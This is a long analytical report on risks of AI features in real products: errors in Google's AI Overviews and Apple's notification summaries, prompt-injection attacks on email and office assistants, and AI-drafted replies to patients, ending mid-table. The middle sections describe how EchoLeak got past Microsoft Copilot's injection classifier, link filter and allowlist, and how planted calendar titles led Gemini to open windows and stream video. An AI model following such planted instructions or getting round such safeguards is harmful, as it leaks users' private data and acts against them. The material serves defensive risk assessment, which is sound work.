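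Xu and colleagues used trending searches instead of test questions and found that 41.9% of summaries were fully supported. That is close to Oumi's figure, but Xu and colleagues found support for 89% of individual claims, while Oumi found support for only 67%. This is probably partly because Oumi compared each claim only with the passages Google's links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues searched the full text of the pages. A typical summary in Xu and colleagues' data contained 12 claims, so most summaries had at least one unsupported claim even though 89% of claims were supported.

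Both teams used language models as judges and checked samples by hand. Xu and colleagues' human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 verdicts. Their software could not read social media pages, which was a bigger problem. If those pages supported every doubtful claim that might have come from them, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for. Webb answers that on Google's own corrected version, Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their original SimpleQA results. This addresses the mistakes but not the choice of questions. People also ask Google for easy facts, which it probably gets right more than 91% of the time, and for advice, which SimpleQA does not cover.

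For the same reason, the most alarming number in the Times article should be treated with caution. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, so a 9% error rate on all of them would mean about 51 million wrong answers an hour. But summaries appeared for only 13.7% of the queries that Xu and colleagues ran. At that rate, there would be about 7 million wrong answers an hour, and fewer still if ordinary queries are easier than SimpleQA's.

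An error rate from a general test of a model is no substitute for any of these figures. In Google's own test, Gemini 3 working alone was wrong 28% of the time, about three times as often as the summaries in Oumi's test. Retrieved pages supply facts that the model lacks, but they can also supply errors that it would not have made, as with the rocks, so a model with a very low error rate could still write bad summaries. The rate also depends on which queries Google chooses to answer. A test that scores only the answer to the question ignores the rest of the summary.

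### Whether readers open the sources

Few readers check the sources cited in Google's AI summaries. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults' browsing in March, found that they clicked on a cited source on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. The researchers reran the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some participants may have originally seen a different page.

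An experiment gives firmer evidence that the summaries cause the drop. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a Chrome extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A second group saw Google as usual, and a third had to use Google's chatbot-style AI Mode. On searches that triggered a summary, people averaged 0.61 clicks on ordinary results when the extension hid it and 0.38 when they could see it. In a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%. The effect came mainly from summaries at the very top of the page.

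In 2024 Google claimed that AI Overviews made users more satisfied and sent better visitors to websites. Agarwal and Sen found neither effect. People without summaries reported finding information just as easily, and visitors who clicked through to websites stayed equally long in both groups. People with summaries checked less, but the experiment did not test whether they ended up with correct answers.

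The missing clicks could also make future summaries worse. Xu and colleagues found advertising on at least half of the cited pages, and publishers earn nothing from it when nobody visits. If publishers produce less as a result, Google's model will have worse pages to draw on, and no test of today's summaries can detect that. The UK's competition authority has proposed giving publishers more control over the use of their pages in AI Overviews. Agarwal and Sen doubt that opting out would bring visitors back, since a summary made from other pages would still answer the query.

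### Experiments with right and wrong answers

To learn how wrong answers affect people, researchers have to control the answers. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people to choose vehicles for a delivery business. For each of five pairs, participants had to find out which vehicle had more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now long out of date.

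On the four routine choices, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the AI tool cut the average time from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. The researchers had picked the fifth pair because the model tended to report one vehicle's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that pair, 47% of the people with the AI tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those with ordinary search.

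The 47% who chose correctly were those who had received a correct answer, since the tool's answers varied with the wording of the query. Nobody who saw the wrong figure noticed the error or asked for the figure again, although it was suspiciously small for such a large vehicle. Afterwards, both groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, used a newer model and a page that resembled Google's. They gave each of 261 participants one of three medical questions, such as whether traction helps low back pain. One group saw only ordinary links, and another also saw an AI overview that the researchers had set up to give a wrong answer. People shown the wrong overview were much less likely to answer correctly than those shown only links, but were almost exactly as confident, at 5.3 on a 7-point scale. Of those shown the wrong overview, 64%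 opened at least one search result, compared with 85% of those shown only links.

| Share of correct answers | Ordinary links | With AI answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spatharioti and colleagues, routine choices | 92% | 95% |
| Same experiment, choice on which the AI often erred | 93% | 47% |
| Bink and colleagues, AI overview always wrong | 66% | 43% |

A third group in Bink and colleagues' experiment saw the incorrect overview and also had a chatbot that coached them in checking sources. They answered correctly 52% of the time, which was not a statistically clear improvement over the group that had only the overview. They spent about three minutes talking to the chatbot, and only 42% of them then opened a search result.

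General warnings may have little effect. Google warns under its summaries that AI can make mistakes. But *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries shown beside user reviews, found that people who were already sceptical of the summaries still followed them. The summary influenced participants more than the reviews did about twice as often as they ranked it the more influential source. Skitka's students also followed an aid they underrated.

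Warnings about a specific figure work better. In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted numbers in red when the model had assigned them a low probability. On the hard choice, accuracy rose from 26% to 53%, because people searched again. However, the researchers had deliberately used an error with a low probability, and a wrong number with a high probability would not be highlighted. Li and Aral found that this kind of highlighting made people trust AI answers less and made them less willing to share them. A company that judges designs by users' trust would therefore drop the highlighting, even if it improved users' decisions.

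### Apple's notification summaries

People mostly trust AI Overviews because they trust Google, which makes the feature, whereas Apple's notification summaries relied on the reputation of organisations that had no part in making them.

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, became available on British iPhones in December 2024. One of the features groups and condenses notifications. That same week, it produced an alert under BBC News' name saying that Luigi Mangione, who was under arrest for the murder of the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Mangione had not shot himself, and the BBC had never reported that he had. The BBC complained to Apple (BBC News, *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, 2024).

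The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted a similar case, in which Apple's feature shortened a New York Times alert about an International Criminal Court arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested". These errors came from shortening the headlines, whereas Google's advice on rocks came from a bad source. Headlines have so few words that losing one can change the meaning completely. Willison believed that a small model on the phone wrote the summaries. If so, no editor could see a summary before its reader did, and the errors would be hard to count afterwards. TheWrap's *Apple AI-Generated News Alert Claims Luigi Mangione Shot Himself* reported that the number of people who received the Mangione alert was unknown.

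A BBC spokesperson told TheWrap that audiences must be able to trust journalism "published in our name", including notifications. The BBC had not asked for Apple's notification summaries and could not correct them, but it risked losing its audience's trust because many readers would blame it for the mistakes. Apple could fix the feature but had less to lose from each mistake. Before launch, a company should list whose names will appear beside the generated text, and find out whether those people or organisations have agreed and how they can get errors corrected.

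Google's summaries also rely on publishers' reputations, though less visibly. Some of the claims that Xu and colleagues checked contradicted a page cited in the same summary. In such cases, the publisher's name makes the claim look better supported than it is.

In January 2025 Apple suspended AI notification summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3, according to Engadget's *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta*. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders had urged Apple to remove the feature, according to ChannelNews' *Apple's Controversial AI-Powered News Summaries Suspended*. Apple put the remaining summaries in italics and warned users that summarising could change a headline's meaning. iDownloadBlog doubted that people would understand the italics in *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news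 and entertainment*. Apple restored news summaries later in 2025, as an option in iOS 26.

Apple suspended the summaries by app category, which is a poor guide to risk. iDrop News' *Apple Shuts Down AI News Summaries in Third iOS 18.3 Beta* points out that the suspension covered Disney+ and even Apple's music-making app GarageBand. Apps outside the category kept their summaries, yet a message from a doctor or a daughter appears under the sender's name just as a news alert appears under the BBC's, and the press is unlikely to find out if a summary distorts it.

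### Ordinary results mislead people too

Defenders of AI summaries can fairly say that most of them are right and that people also get wrong answers from links. In Bink and colleagues' experiment, a third of the people given ordinary links answered incorrectly. The correct answer was "no" for two of the three treatments, but result descriptions that pointed only to "yes" were about twice as common as those that pointed only to "no", and people overwhelmingly clicked on the "yes" results.

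*Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025) contains a comparison more favourable to AI. Teachers in Sierra Leone rated answers to a sample of 100 queries without knowing whether each came from an AI tool or a web page. They found inaccurate information in 10% of the AI answers and 31% of the web results. However, each web result was one page picked at random from the top five, whereas someone searching can compare several. The teachers may also have missed errors that sounded plausible, and the researchers confirmed at least three fabrications among the AI answers.

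Whether summaries help on balance depends largely on how well people manage without them. In Spatharioti and colleagues' study, shoppers using ordinary search chose correctly about 92% of the time. If shoppers accept whatever an AI tool tells them, they can be no more accurate than the tool. A tool that is wrong more than about 8% of the time would then lead them to decide faster but less accurately.

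The calculation is different for the medical questions, which were harder. A wrong overview lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points. If one in ten overviews on such questions were wrong, a correct overview would need to raise accuracy by only about 2.5 points for the gains to offset the losses. It might well raise accuracy by more, since many people answered incorrectly with links alone. The average effect of AI summaries on hard health questions could therefore easily be positive, though this is a guess because Bink and colleagues did not test correct overviews.

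An average of this kind gives a wrong answer about jet lag the same weight as wrong advice about pancreatic cancer. It is also a weak argument for any particular summary, because Google can withhold summaries for the kinds of question where errors are most dangerous and keep them elsewhere. To choose well, Google would need experiments that measure the marginal risk for each kind of question. Li and Aral wrote that only search engines can run such experiments on real searches, but Agarwal and Sen's extension shows that outsiders can too. They would only have to add questions with known answers.

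The reply is much weaker for Apple's news alerts, because the alternative to the summary was the BBC's own headline, which was accurate and already short enough to read at a glance.

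## Assistants inside email, office software and browsers

Most of the false summaries in search results and notifications were accidents. An assistant in an email account is also exposed to deliberate attacks, because anyone who knows the account's address can send it text to read.

In an employee's work account, an AI model reads strangers' messages alongside private files, and it may be able to send messages, open web addresses or change the calendar. This could give a thief a way to get the company's plans, which the same model in an empty chat window would not.

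### Three conditions for theft

Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) names three features that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Through indirect prompt injection, an attacker can plant text in the untrusted content that directs the model to send the private data out.

The attack is possible because the host product combines the company's instructions, the user's question and any emails or documents that seem relevant into one long text before the model answers. Ordinary software treats outside material as data, but Microsoft explains in its guidance on threat modelling that an AI system receives data and instructions in a single stream. If an email contains the sentence "Please send me the latest budget", the wording alone does not show whether it is a request to the employee,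 a quotation from an older message or an attempt to command the assistant.

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem in databases, where attackers type commands into a form that asks for a name or a date. A program can defend against this by checking that a date is in the expected format. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out that ordinary language has no fixed format, so this defence does not work for prompts.

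In security engineering, a *trust boundary* is a point where data from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of a system. Email has always had one at the inbox. A stranger can deliver a message, but that message cannot open the others. When an assistant reads the stranger's message together with confidential files, the boundary is inside the model's input, and the model may not enforce it. Microsoft recommends treating every point where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default.

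Removing any one of Willison's three conditions blocks the theft:

| Condition removed | Example | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The assistant summarises public web pages and has no access to the user's accounts | Distort the summary |
| Untrusted content | The assistant reads only documents written by the company's own staff | Nothing from outside, though a dishonest employee could plant text |
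| A way out | The assistant reads everything but can only display plain text to the user | Distort the answer, without receiving any data |

The rule covers theft, but other harms do not require all three conditions. To delete somebody's appointments, an attacker needs only untrusted content and an assistant with permission to delete. To deceive the user, an attacker needs only for the user to believe the assistant's answer. Removing any of the three conditions also makes the assistant less useful. People want an email assistant because it can read a client's message, find the relevant internal file and draft a reply, which requires all three.

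Information can also leak in ways that are hard to notice. An assistant that cannot send email may still display pictures from the web. To fetch a picture, the user's program sends a request to another computer, and the request can carry that information.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, showed that an outsider could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by emailing an employee. Copilot is the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of security flaws).

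The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats to answer a question, so the attacker's email only had to turn up in a search. The email led Copilot to put sensitive information into a web address in its answer. The program displaying the answer then automatically contacted that address, sending the information with the request.

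*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) reports that the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the conversation so far and any emails, documents or Teams messages it had retrieved. Copilot can read only what the employee using it can open, so the attack could not reach everything the company owned, but it could still expose a great deal if that employee was, for example, a finance director.

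Microsoft had built several protections, and the researchers got past all of them:

| Protection | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for planted instructions | Keep malicious text away from the model | The email read like ordinary business instructions to a colleague |
| A filter on links in Copilot's answers | Remove links to outside websites | The filter missed some ways of writing a link |
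| A list of sites from which the page may load content | Block contact with unknown servers | A Microsoft service on the list passed the request on |
| References to the documents behind an answer | Let the employee see where it came from | The email's text led Copilot to leave it out |

Testing GPT-4 alone, the OpenAI model that Copilot ran on, would not have uncovered this route, because the route depended on a Teams service that relayed requests to outside servers. A conventional security review of Teams might have found the relay and thought it fairly harmless, because before Copilot no component inside the account would follow a stranger's written instructions and put secrets into a web address.

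Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack on Copilot from February 2024, in which a phishing email led the assistant to collect information from the inbox and hide it in a link that the employee had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, and within about six months Aim Labs had a version, EchoLeak, that needed no click. Each fix had blocked one way for data to leave, but Copilot still read strangers' emails alongside private files. On the day EchoLeak became public, Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen attacks of this type in a dozen products.

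Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue, shows the same score. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both ratings describe a flaw that an attacker could use over a network without an account and without any action by the victim, although the employee did have to ask Copilot something at some point, which is normal use of the product.

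Aim Labs reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which began to fix it in the spring and finished in May. Both made it public on 11 June 2025. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Aim Labs knew of no setting that customers could have used to prevent the attack before then. A company that runs a feature centrally can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, but they depend on the company to do it.

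Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers, and Aim Labs knew of none affected. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because a victim would notice little of an attack that hides its source and sends data through Microsoft's own service. Microsoft, however, is well placed to search its records for requests that sent data this way.

Some descriptions of EchoLeak are stronger than the evidence. Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle. It affected a real product but has no known victims, and their account relies mostly on Aim Labs' report. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it gains from presenting them as a new class of threat. The demonstration is still convincing, and Microsoft's own severity score was the higher of the two scores.

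A standalone assistant can pose the same risks if users can connect it to their email. The connection lets the assistant read private messages and lets strangers send it text, as if it were built into the email product. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's research feature when it was connected to Gmail. An email with hidden text could make the feature search the inbox and send what it found to an attacker. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, the user's browser and an employer's monitoring software on their computer might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August. An assessment has to cover what users can connect to the product as well as what the company ships with it.

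The more lasting remedies create a boundary that Copilot lacked, between outside text and internal data. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside text separate from internal documents in the model's input, marking where each piece came from, and limiting what an answer can draw on when outside text is present. Ravia similarly proposes that an email from outside the organisation should not be able to direct the model to internal data. Marking alone is a weak boundary because it works only if the model follows the marks. Refusing to combine the two kinds of text is much stronger, but an assistant that cannot consider a customer's complaint and the customer's file together is not much use. Microsoft accepts in its guidance that some failures will remain and concentrates on limiting the damage.

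### Files that staff could always open

Copilot can expose confidential information without any attacker. In most large organisations, employees have permission to open files that nobody meant them to see. Someone shares a folder with the whole company to save time, or a manager changes jobs and keeps the old access. These mistakes often do little harm for years because nobody knows the files exist.

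An assistant that searches everything an employee can open removes this accidental protection. For example, the personnel department may have once saved a spreadsheet of salaries on an internal site and left it open to all staff. An employee who asks the assistant what a team leader usually earns, hoping for a published pay scale, could then get the names and salaries of four colleagues. This can happen without the assistant breaking any access rule or the employee doing anything wrong.

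The assistant adds less risk than the example implies, since the spreadsheet was already accessible and a determined snoop might have found it with an ordinary search. But that search would have meant guessing the right words and opening files one by one. The assistant can take a vague question, read the files and combine details from several places, so people will come across secrets they were not looking for.

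Overly broad file permissions make prompt injection more harmful, because an attack like EchoLeak could also steal files that the employee can open but doesn't need. Better resistance to prompt injection would not fix the permissions. The remedy is for the customer to correct them, preferably before switching the assistant on, and to test the assistant by asking it about salaries, redundancies and passwords from an ordinary employee's account. Microsoft cannot run that test for customers while developing the product, because the risk depends on how each customer has shared its files, so it can differ greatly between companies using the same assistant.

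### How researchers attacked Gemini with invitations

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tried to assess a whole product rather than a single flaw like EchoLeak. They studied Google's Gemini assistants on the web and on phones, including Google Assistant, which can read a user's email and calendar, control home devices and, on Android phones, open other apps.

The attacker needed only the victim's email address to send an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. The attacker could plant text in something as short as a title. When the victim asked Gemini about the day's meetings, Gemini read the title along with the rest of the calendar. The researchers, who tested only their own accounts and homes, got Gemini to insult the user, delete an appointment, reveal the titles of meetings, open a window, switch on a boiler and start a Zoom call that transmitted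 the user's video.

A calendar feature that had only been annoying added to the danger. It lets anyone's invitation appear in a user's calendar automatically, and the researchers think most people leave that setting unchanged. Google offers a stricter setting but warns that it may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts. The stricter setting would also do little against a jealous spouse or a former friend, whom the researchers count among the likely attackers.

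Google had put barriers between the parts of Gemini that kept the part that reads the calendar from directly operating the part that controls the home. But the barriers did not stop the calendar part from passing its output to a central model that could operate both, so a stranger's text reached the window through a component that Google trusted.

#### Scoring the threats

Nassi and colleagues adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard used by carmakers. They listed what a user could lose and who might attack, then scored each threat for impact and likelihood. They used a table to combine the two scores into a risk rating, and estimated how much the ratings would fall with better defences.

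Each threat receives one of five impact scores, from negligible to critical, in each of four categories: financial, operational, safety and privacy. A financial loss above $10,000 is critical, and one below $100 is minor. The threat's overall impact is the highest of its four scores. Opening a window is severe for safety, because a burglar could climb in, but critical for privacy, because somebody could photograph the resident, so its overall impact is critical.

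Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher number means an easier attack. The paper's descriptions give these scores for a typical attack, before and after the defences that the researchers propose:

| Factor | Without the defences | With the defences |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equipment | 3 (laptop or phone) | 1 (cluster of graphics processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (computing graduate) | 1 (AI expert) |
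| Opportunity | 3 (at any time) | 3 (at any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (victim's email address) | 0 (how the assistant works inside) |
| Preparation | 3 (less than a day) | 0 (several months) |
| Victim's part | 2 (an everyday question) | 2 (an everyday question) |
| **Average** | **2.50, "very likely"** | **1.17, "unlikely"** |

A critical impact combined with a "very likely" attack produces a critical risk. With an "unlikely" attack, the risk is medium. The researchers arrived at these ratings:

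| Threat | Without the defences | With the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitting the user's video, opening windows, stealing emails, a self-spreading email attack | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive messages, switching on the boiler, switching the lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting appointments, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
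| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

The paper reports that 73% of the threats were high to critical, but only 10 of the 14 it lists are, which is 71%. The higher figure would fit 11 of 15, perhaps because the paper's table has two entries for the video attack. The percentage depends on which threats the researchers chose to list, and including more minor threats would have lowered it. The paper says attackers could build one of the four critical threats, the self-spreading attack, from the email theft.

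"Very likely" is also a misleading label, because the six scores measure how easy an attack is. The researchers had no data on how often anyone tries one, and an easy attack can still be rare. The scores are better suited to deciding which weakness to fix first than to predicting how many users will be harmed.

The first set of ratings holds up well as a ranking. If every attack's total were four points lower, the same ten threats would still rate high or above. The second set is much less robust. Its average of 1.17 is just below the 1.2 limit for an "unlikely" attack. If a computing graduate, rather than an AI expert, could get past the defences, the average would rise to 1.33 and six threats would be high again. The second set also gives all five classes of attack the same improved scores, even though all five defences apply to some classes and only one applies to the misuse of the calendar's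 own functions.

The researchers estimated those lower ratings for defences they had proposed. They did not retest Gemini after Google's repairs, so the ratings do not measure how safe Google made it.

Google learned of the attacks on 22 February 2025 and asked for 90 days to respond. It added more requests for user confirmation, stricter handling of suspicious web addresses and a classifier to detect planted instructions. In a statement printed in the paper, Google wrote that it had rerun the original attacks and many variations and confirmed that its defences were robust, but it gave no success rate. It also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had used them to open their own windows.

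### Assistants that act in browsers and on phones

Some of the Gemini attacks reached beyond Google's own products. On Android, Gemini could open other apps, each with its own permissions. Zoom, for example, had permission to use the camera for video calls, so a stranger's invitation could lead to Gemini opening Zoom and showing live video of the user's room, even though Zoom had added no AI feature. The paper's attacks through other apps worked only on Android because they relied on permissions that the operating system gave the assistant. A risk assessment of this kind of assistant has to cover the other apps on the phone, including those whose makers assessed them years ago without considering the assistant.

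A browser assistant that acts for its user meets all three of Willison's conditions. It reads pages that strangers wrote, the user may have signed in to a bank or an email account, and it can click and fill in forms. A company cannot remove any of these without defeating the product's purpose. An attacker may not need to target a particular person. Nassi and colleagues warn that attackers could plant text in public places, such as a restaurant's listing on a map, to reach any assistant that looks for somewhere to eat. They also expect attacks on features that run a model whenever a message arrives, without the user asking for anything, and name Apple's notification summaries as an example.

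Companies therefore try to contain these assistants with several partial defences. One is a separate model that checks the first, such as Google's classifier, which looks for planted instructions before Gemini acts on them. Nassi and colleagues suggest a check that does not have to recognise an attack. The host works out what the assistant would do with and without the outside text, and asks the user when the results differ. A restaurant listing should affect which restaurant the assistant recommends, but not whether it opens the user's email. However, outside text often should change the result, so a crude comparison would interrupt people constantly.

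Another defence is to limit what the assistant can access. Microsoft recommends lists of approved sources and destinations, and the least access that a task requires. An assistant booking a train could open the railway's site and the user's calendar, but not the user's bank account. Such lists can fail, as in EchoLeak, where the stolen data left through an approved Microsoft address. Every approved site therefore has to be safe in both what it contains and what it passes on, which makes a site where anybody can post a poor candidate.

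The last safeguard is usually the user. Google now asks for confirmation before sensitive operations, and Microsoft advises human approval for risky or irreversible ones. Confirmation works well when the request is plainly absurd, such as opening a window after a question about meetings, but badly when the attack resembles the task. Someone who has asked for help with paying invoices may approve a payment without noticing that the account number came from a stranger's email. Automation bias makes this more likely, since people who use an assistant to save effort have little reason to check. Nassi and colleagues excluded a countdown with a cancel button from their calculation because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack, but they included confirmations, which have much the same weakness.

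A useful confirmation would show the exact action, where the money or data is going, and which outside text led to the request. It would also be rare, because users who are asked before every click will learn to say yes automatically.

A low attack success rate, like a low average error rate, can still mean many failures when a product is widely used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planted instruction works on 0.5% of the assistants that read it and that users approve 40% of the harmful actions it leads to. On a page that assistants visit 200,000 times a day, the attacker would succeed 400 times a day. Microsoft's guidance makes a similar point about scale, warning that multiplying a high impact by a low likelihood "often creates false comfort". It advises companies to set priorities by impact and to use likelihood to choose the response. The warning is a fair objection to the table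 Nassi and colleagues used, in which even a critical impact counts as a low risk if the attack is unlikely enough.

Any rate measured in a test applies only to the attacks in that test. An attacker can keep rewriting his text until it works, so a company's red team, the testers who play the attacker, must do the same for its figures to be very informative. EchoLeak got past a classifier that Microsoft had built for this kind of attack.

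### The UK regulators' letter on personal agents

British regulators have begun to address these assistants specifically. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commission (formerly the ICO, which investigated Snap). On 30 October 2026 the DRCF published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, a statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. A joint letter followed on 16 November.

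The regulators addressed DRCF's *Joint Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026) to ministers, including the Chancellor and the Minister for AI. According to its page, the letter reports on the regulators' joint work and sets out what they expect of companies that bring such agents to market. Loosemore, in *Latest Agentic Score* (2026), writes that the regulators want companies to approach them "early and openly", and quotes their complaint that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". He adds his own example of the products concerned, Meta's agent Muse.

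Snap's My AI shows why timing matters to regulators. Snap met the ICO only after the full launch, when making the design safer would have meant changing a product people were already using. Agents are also harder to regulate because no single regulator oversees everything they do. The same assistant might read private messages, compare prices, move money and post in public, which would concern all four regulators. A company that has discussed data protection with one of them would still have to deal with mistaken payments.

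The FCA followed on 23 November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for companies that develop or deploy such products in financial services. It addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

Loosemore welcomes the regulators' work but criticises the government for not publishing its own position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. A shopper who receives the wrong shoes can return them, but someone whose agent makes a false statement in a benefit claim may lose income or be accused of fraud. The office that receives the claim may not know that an agent wrote it.

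## AI-drafted replies to patients inside medical records

Email and browser assistants often ask users to approve risky actions. When a model drafts a reply to a patient, the main safeguard for every message is approval by a trained clinician.

A patient sends a message through a clinic's portal, the website or app where patients also read test results. A model inside the record system drafts a reply, sometimes using parts of the patient's chart. A doctor or nurse can edit the draft and send it, or discard it and write their own. The patient receives the reply in the clinician's name.

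*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals to an American Hospital Association survey. In 2025, 42% of the hospitals used AI to generate portal messages. Of these, 77% got the tool solely from the company that supplied their record system, a higher share than for any other use in the survey. A hospital's choice of record system, often made years earlier, therefore tends to determine which tool drafts messages to its patients.

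The record system also creates risks that a chatbot would not have. For example, a parent may write from a teenager's account, and a draft based on the chart could reveal something the teenager told the doctor in confidence. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test of this risk in which GPT-4 recognised 76% of the messages that came from someone other than the patient, and revealed confidential information unprompted in fewer than 1% of cases.

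Suppliers and hospitals can tolerate some bad drafts if clinicians catch them. An assessment therefore has to measure how well clinicians do so.

### Drafts for cancer patients

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. GPT-4 generated 100 fictional cancer patients, each with a question, and an oncologist edited the cases to make them realistic. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages as they normally would, and later edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send. Each doctor handled 26 cases in each stage.

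The doctors judged that a draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%), and a risk of death in one (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was, or failed to make the urgency clear. An exam on medical facts would be a poor test for this weakness.

The drafts also changed what doctors told their patients. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. Doctors writing alone were more likely to tell a patient to come in, or to say what they themselves would do next, while the drafts contained more explanation and self-care advice. The edited replies still resembled the drafts much more than they resembled the replies doctors had written alone.

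Doctors also agreed with each other more when they had a draft. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, the average rose from 0.10 to 0.52. More agreement could be an improvement, since patients with the same problem should get similar advice. But Chen and colleagues suspect that doctors were adopting the model's assessment of the case instead of using the draft to express their own. If so, a draft that understates an emergency could lead several doctors to make the same mistake.

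The experiment was small, the patients were invented, and the harm figures are the doctors' opinions. The article also doesn't give the number of harmful drafts the doctors fixed.

### Planted errors in primary care

A *seeded-error study* can provide that count, because researchers plant known errors in AI output and see how many users catch. Biro and colleagues ran one with 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area, and published it in 2025. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI drafts to edit and send. Four drafts contained errors:

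- a misspelt drug name;
- outdated advice on Covid vaccination;
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 65% of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unchanged. Only five doctors caught the problem with the child. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports an average miss rate of 66.6%. One doctor dealt with all four errors. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

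These figures also show that, for each error, at least 20% edited the draft but left the error in, because at least 65% missed it and at most 45% sent the draft untouched. A hospital that treats frequent edits as proof of careful review could therefore be badly mistaken.

The miss rate in a clinic could be higher if errors are rarer there than in the experiment, where more than a fifth of the drafts contained one, because people tend to grow less vigilant as errors become rarer. It could also be lower, since doctors may take more care when a real child could die. All the doctors worked from drafts, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would have made similar mistakes without them.

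### From faulty drafts to faulty replies

Multiplying the share of drafts with a serious error by the share of errors that clinicians miss gives the share of all drafts that reach patients with a serious error. With the figures from the two experiments:

**7.1% × 66.6% = 4.7%, or about 47 in every 1,000 drafts**

This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines cancer specialists' opinions of one set of drafts with primary care doctors' mistakes on another, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. It is more useful for working out what happens when a better model makes clinicians less careful. Only the first row of the table below uses reported figures.

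| Situation | Drafts with a serious error | Errors missed | Errors reaching patients, per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The two experiments combined | 7.1% | 66.6% | 47 |
| Slightly better model, less careful review | 5.5% | 86% | 47 |
| Much better model, no review at all | 3.5% | 100% | 35 |
| Original model, very careful review | 7.1% | 20% | 14 |
| Much better model, that review now lax | 3.5% | 60% | 21 |

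A better model is no safer if the miss rate rises by at least the same factor as the draft error rate falls. Whether that can happen depends on what share of errors reviewers caught to begin with. If clinicians who already miss two thirds of errors stopped checking altogether, the number of errors reaching patients would rise by only half, so a model that made fewer than two thirds as many errors would be an improvement even with no review. But if a clinic that catches 80% of errors stopped checking, five times as many would reach patients. In the last two rows, the better model makes half as many errors, yet more errors reach patients because the miss rate triples.

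### What doctors get wrong on their own

Doctors who write their own replies also make mistakes, so the marginal risk is the difference between their error rate and the 47 errors per 1,000 drafts. If doctors made serious errors in more than 47 of every 1,000 unaided replies, even these drafts would reduce harm.

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) compared AI-assisted answers with a baseline of answers doctors wrote without AI. Nine eye doctors at an Indian hospital group answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing GPT-4o's draft directly, and telling the model what to change. Other doctors in the study then rated the 432 answers without being told how each had been written.

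| | Written alone | Draft edited directly | Draft edited by instruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
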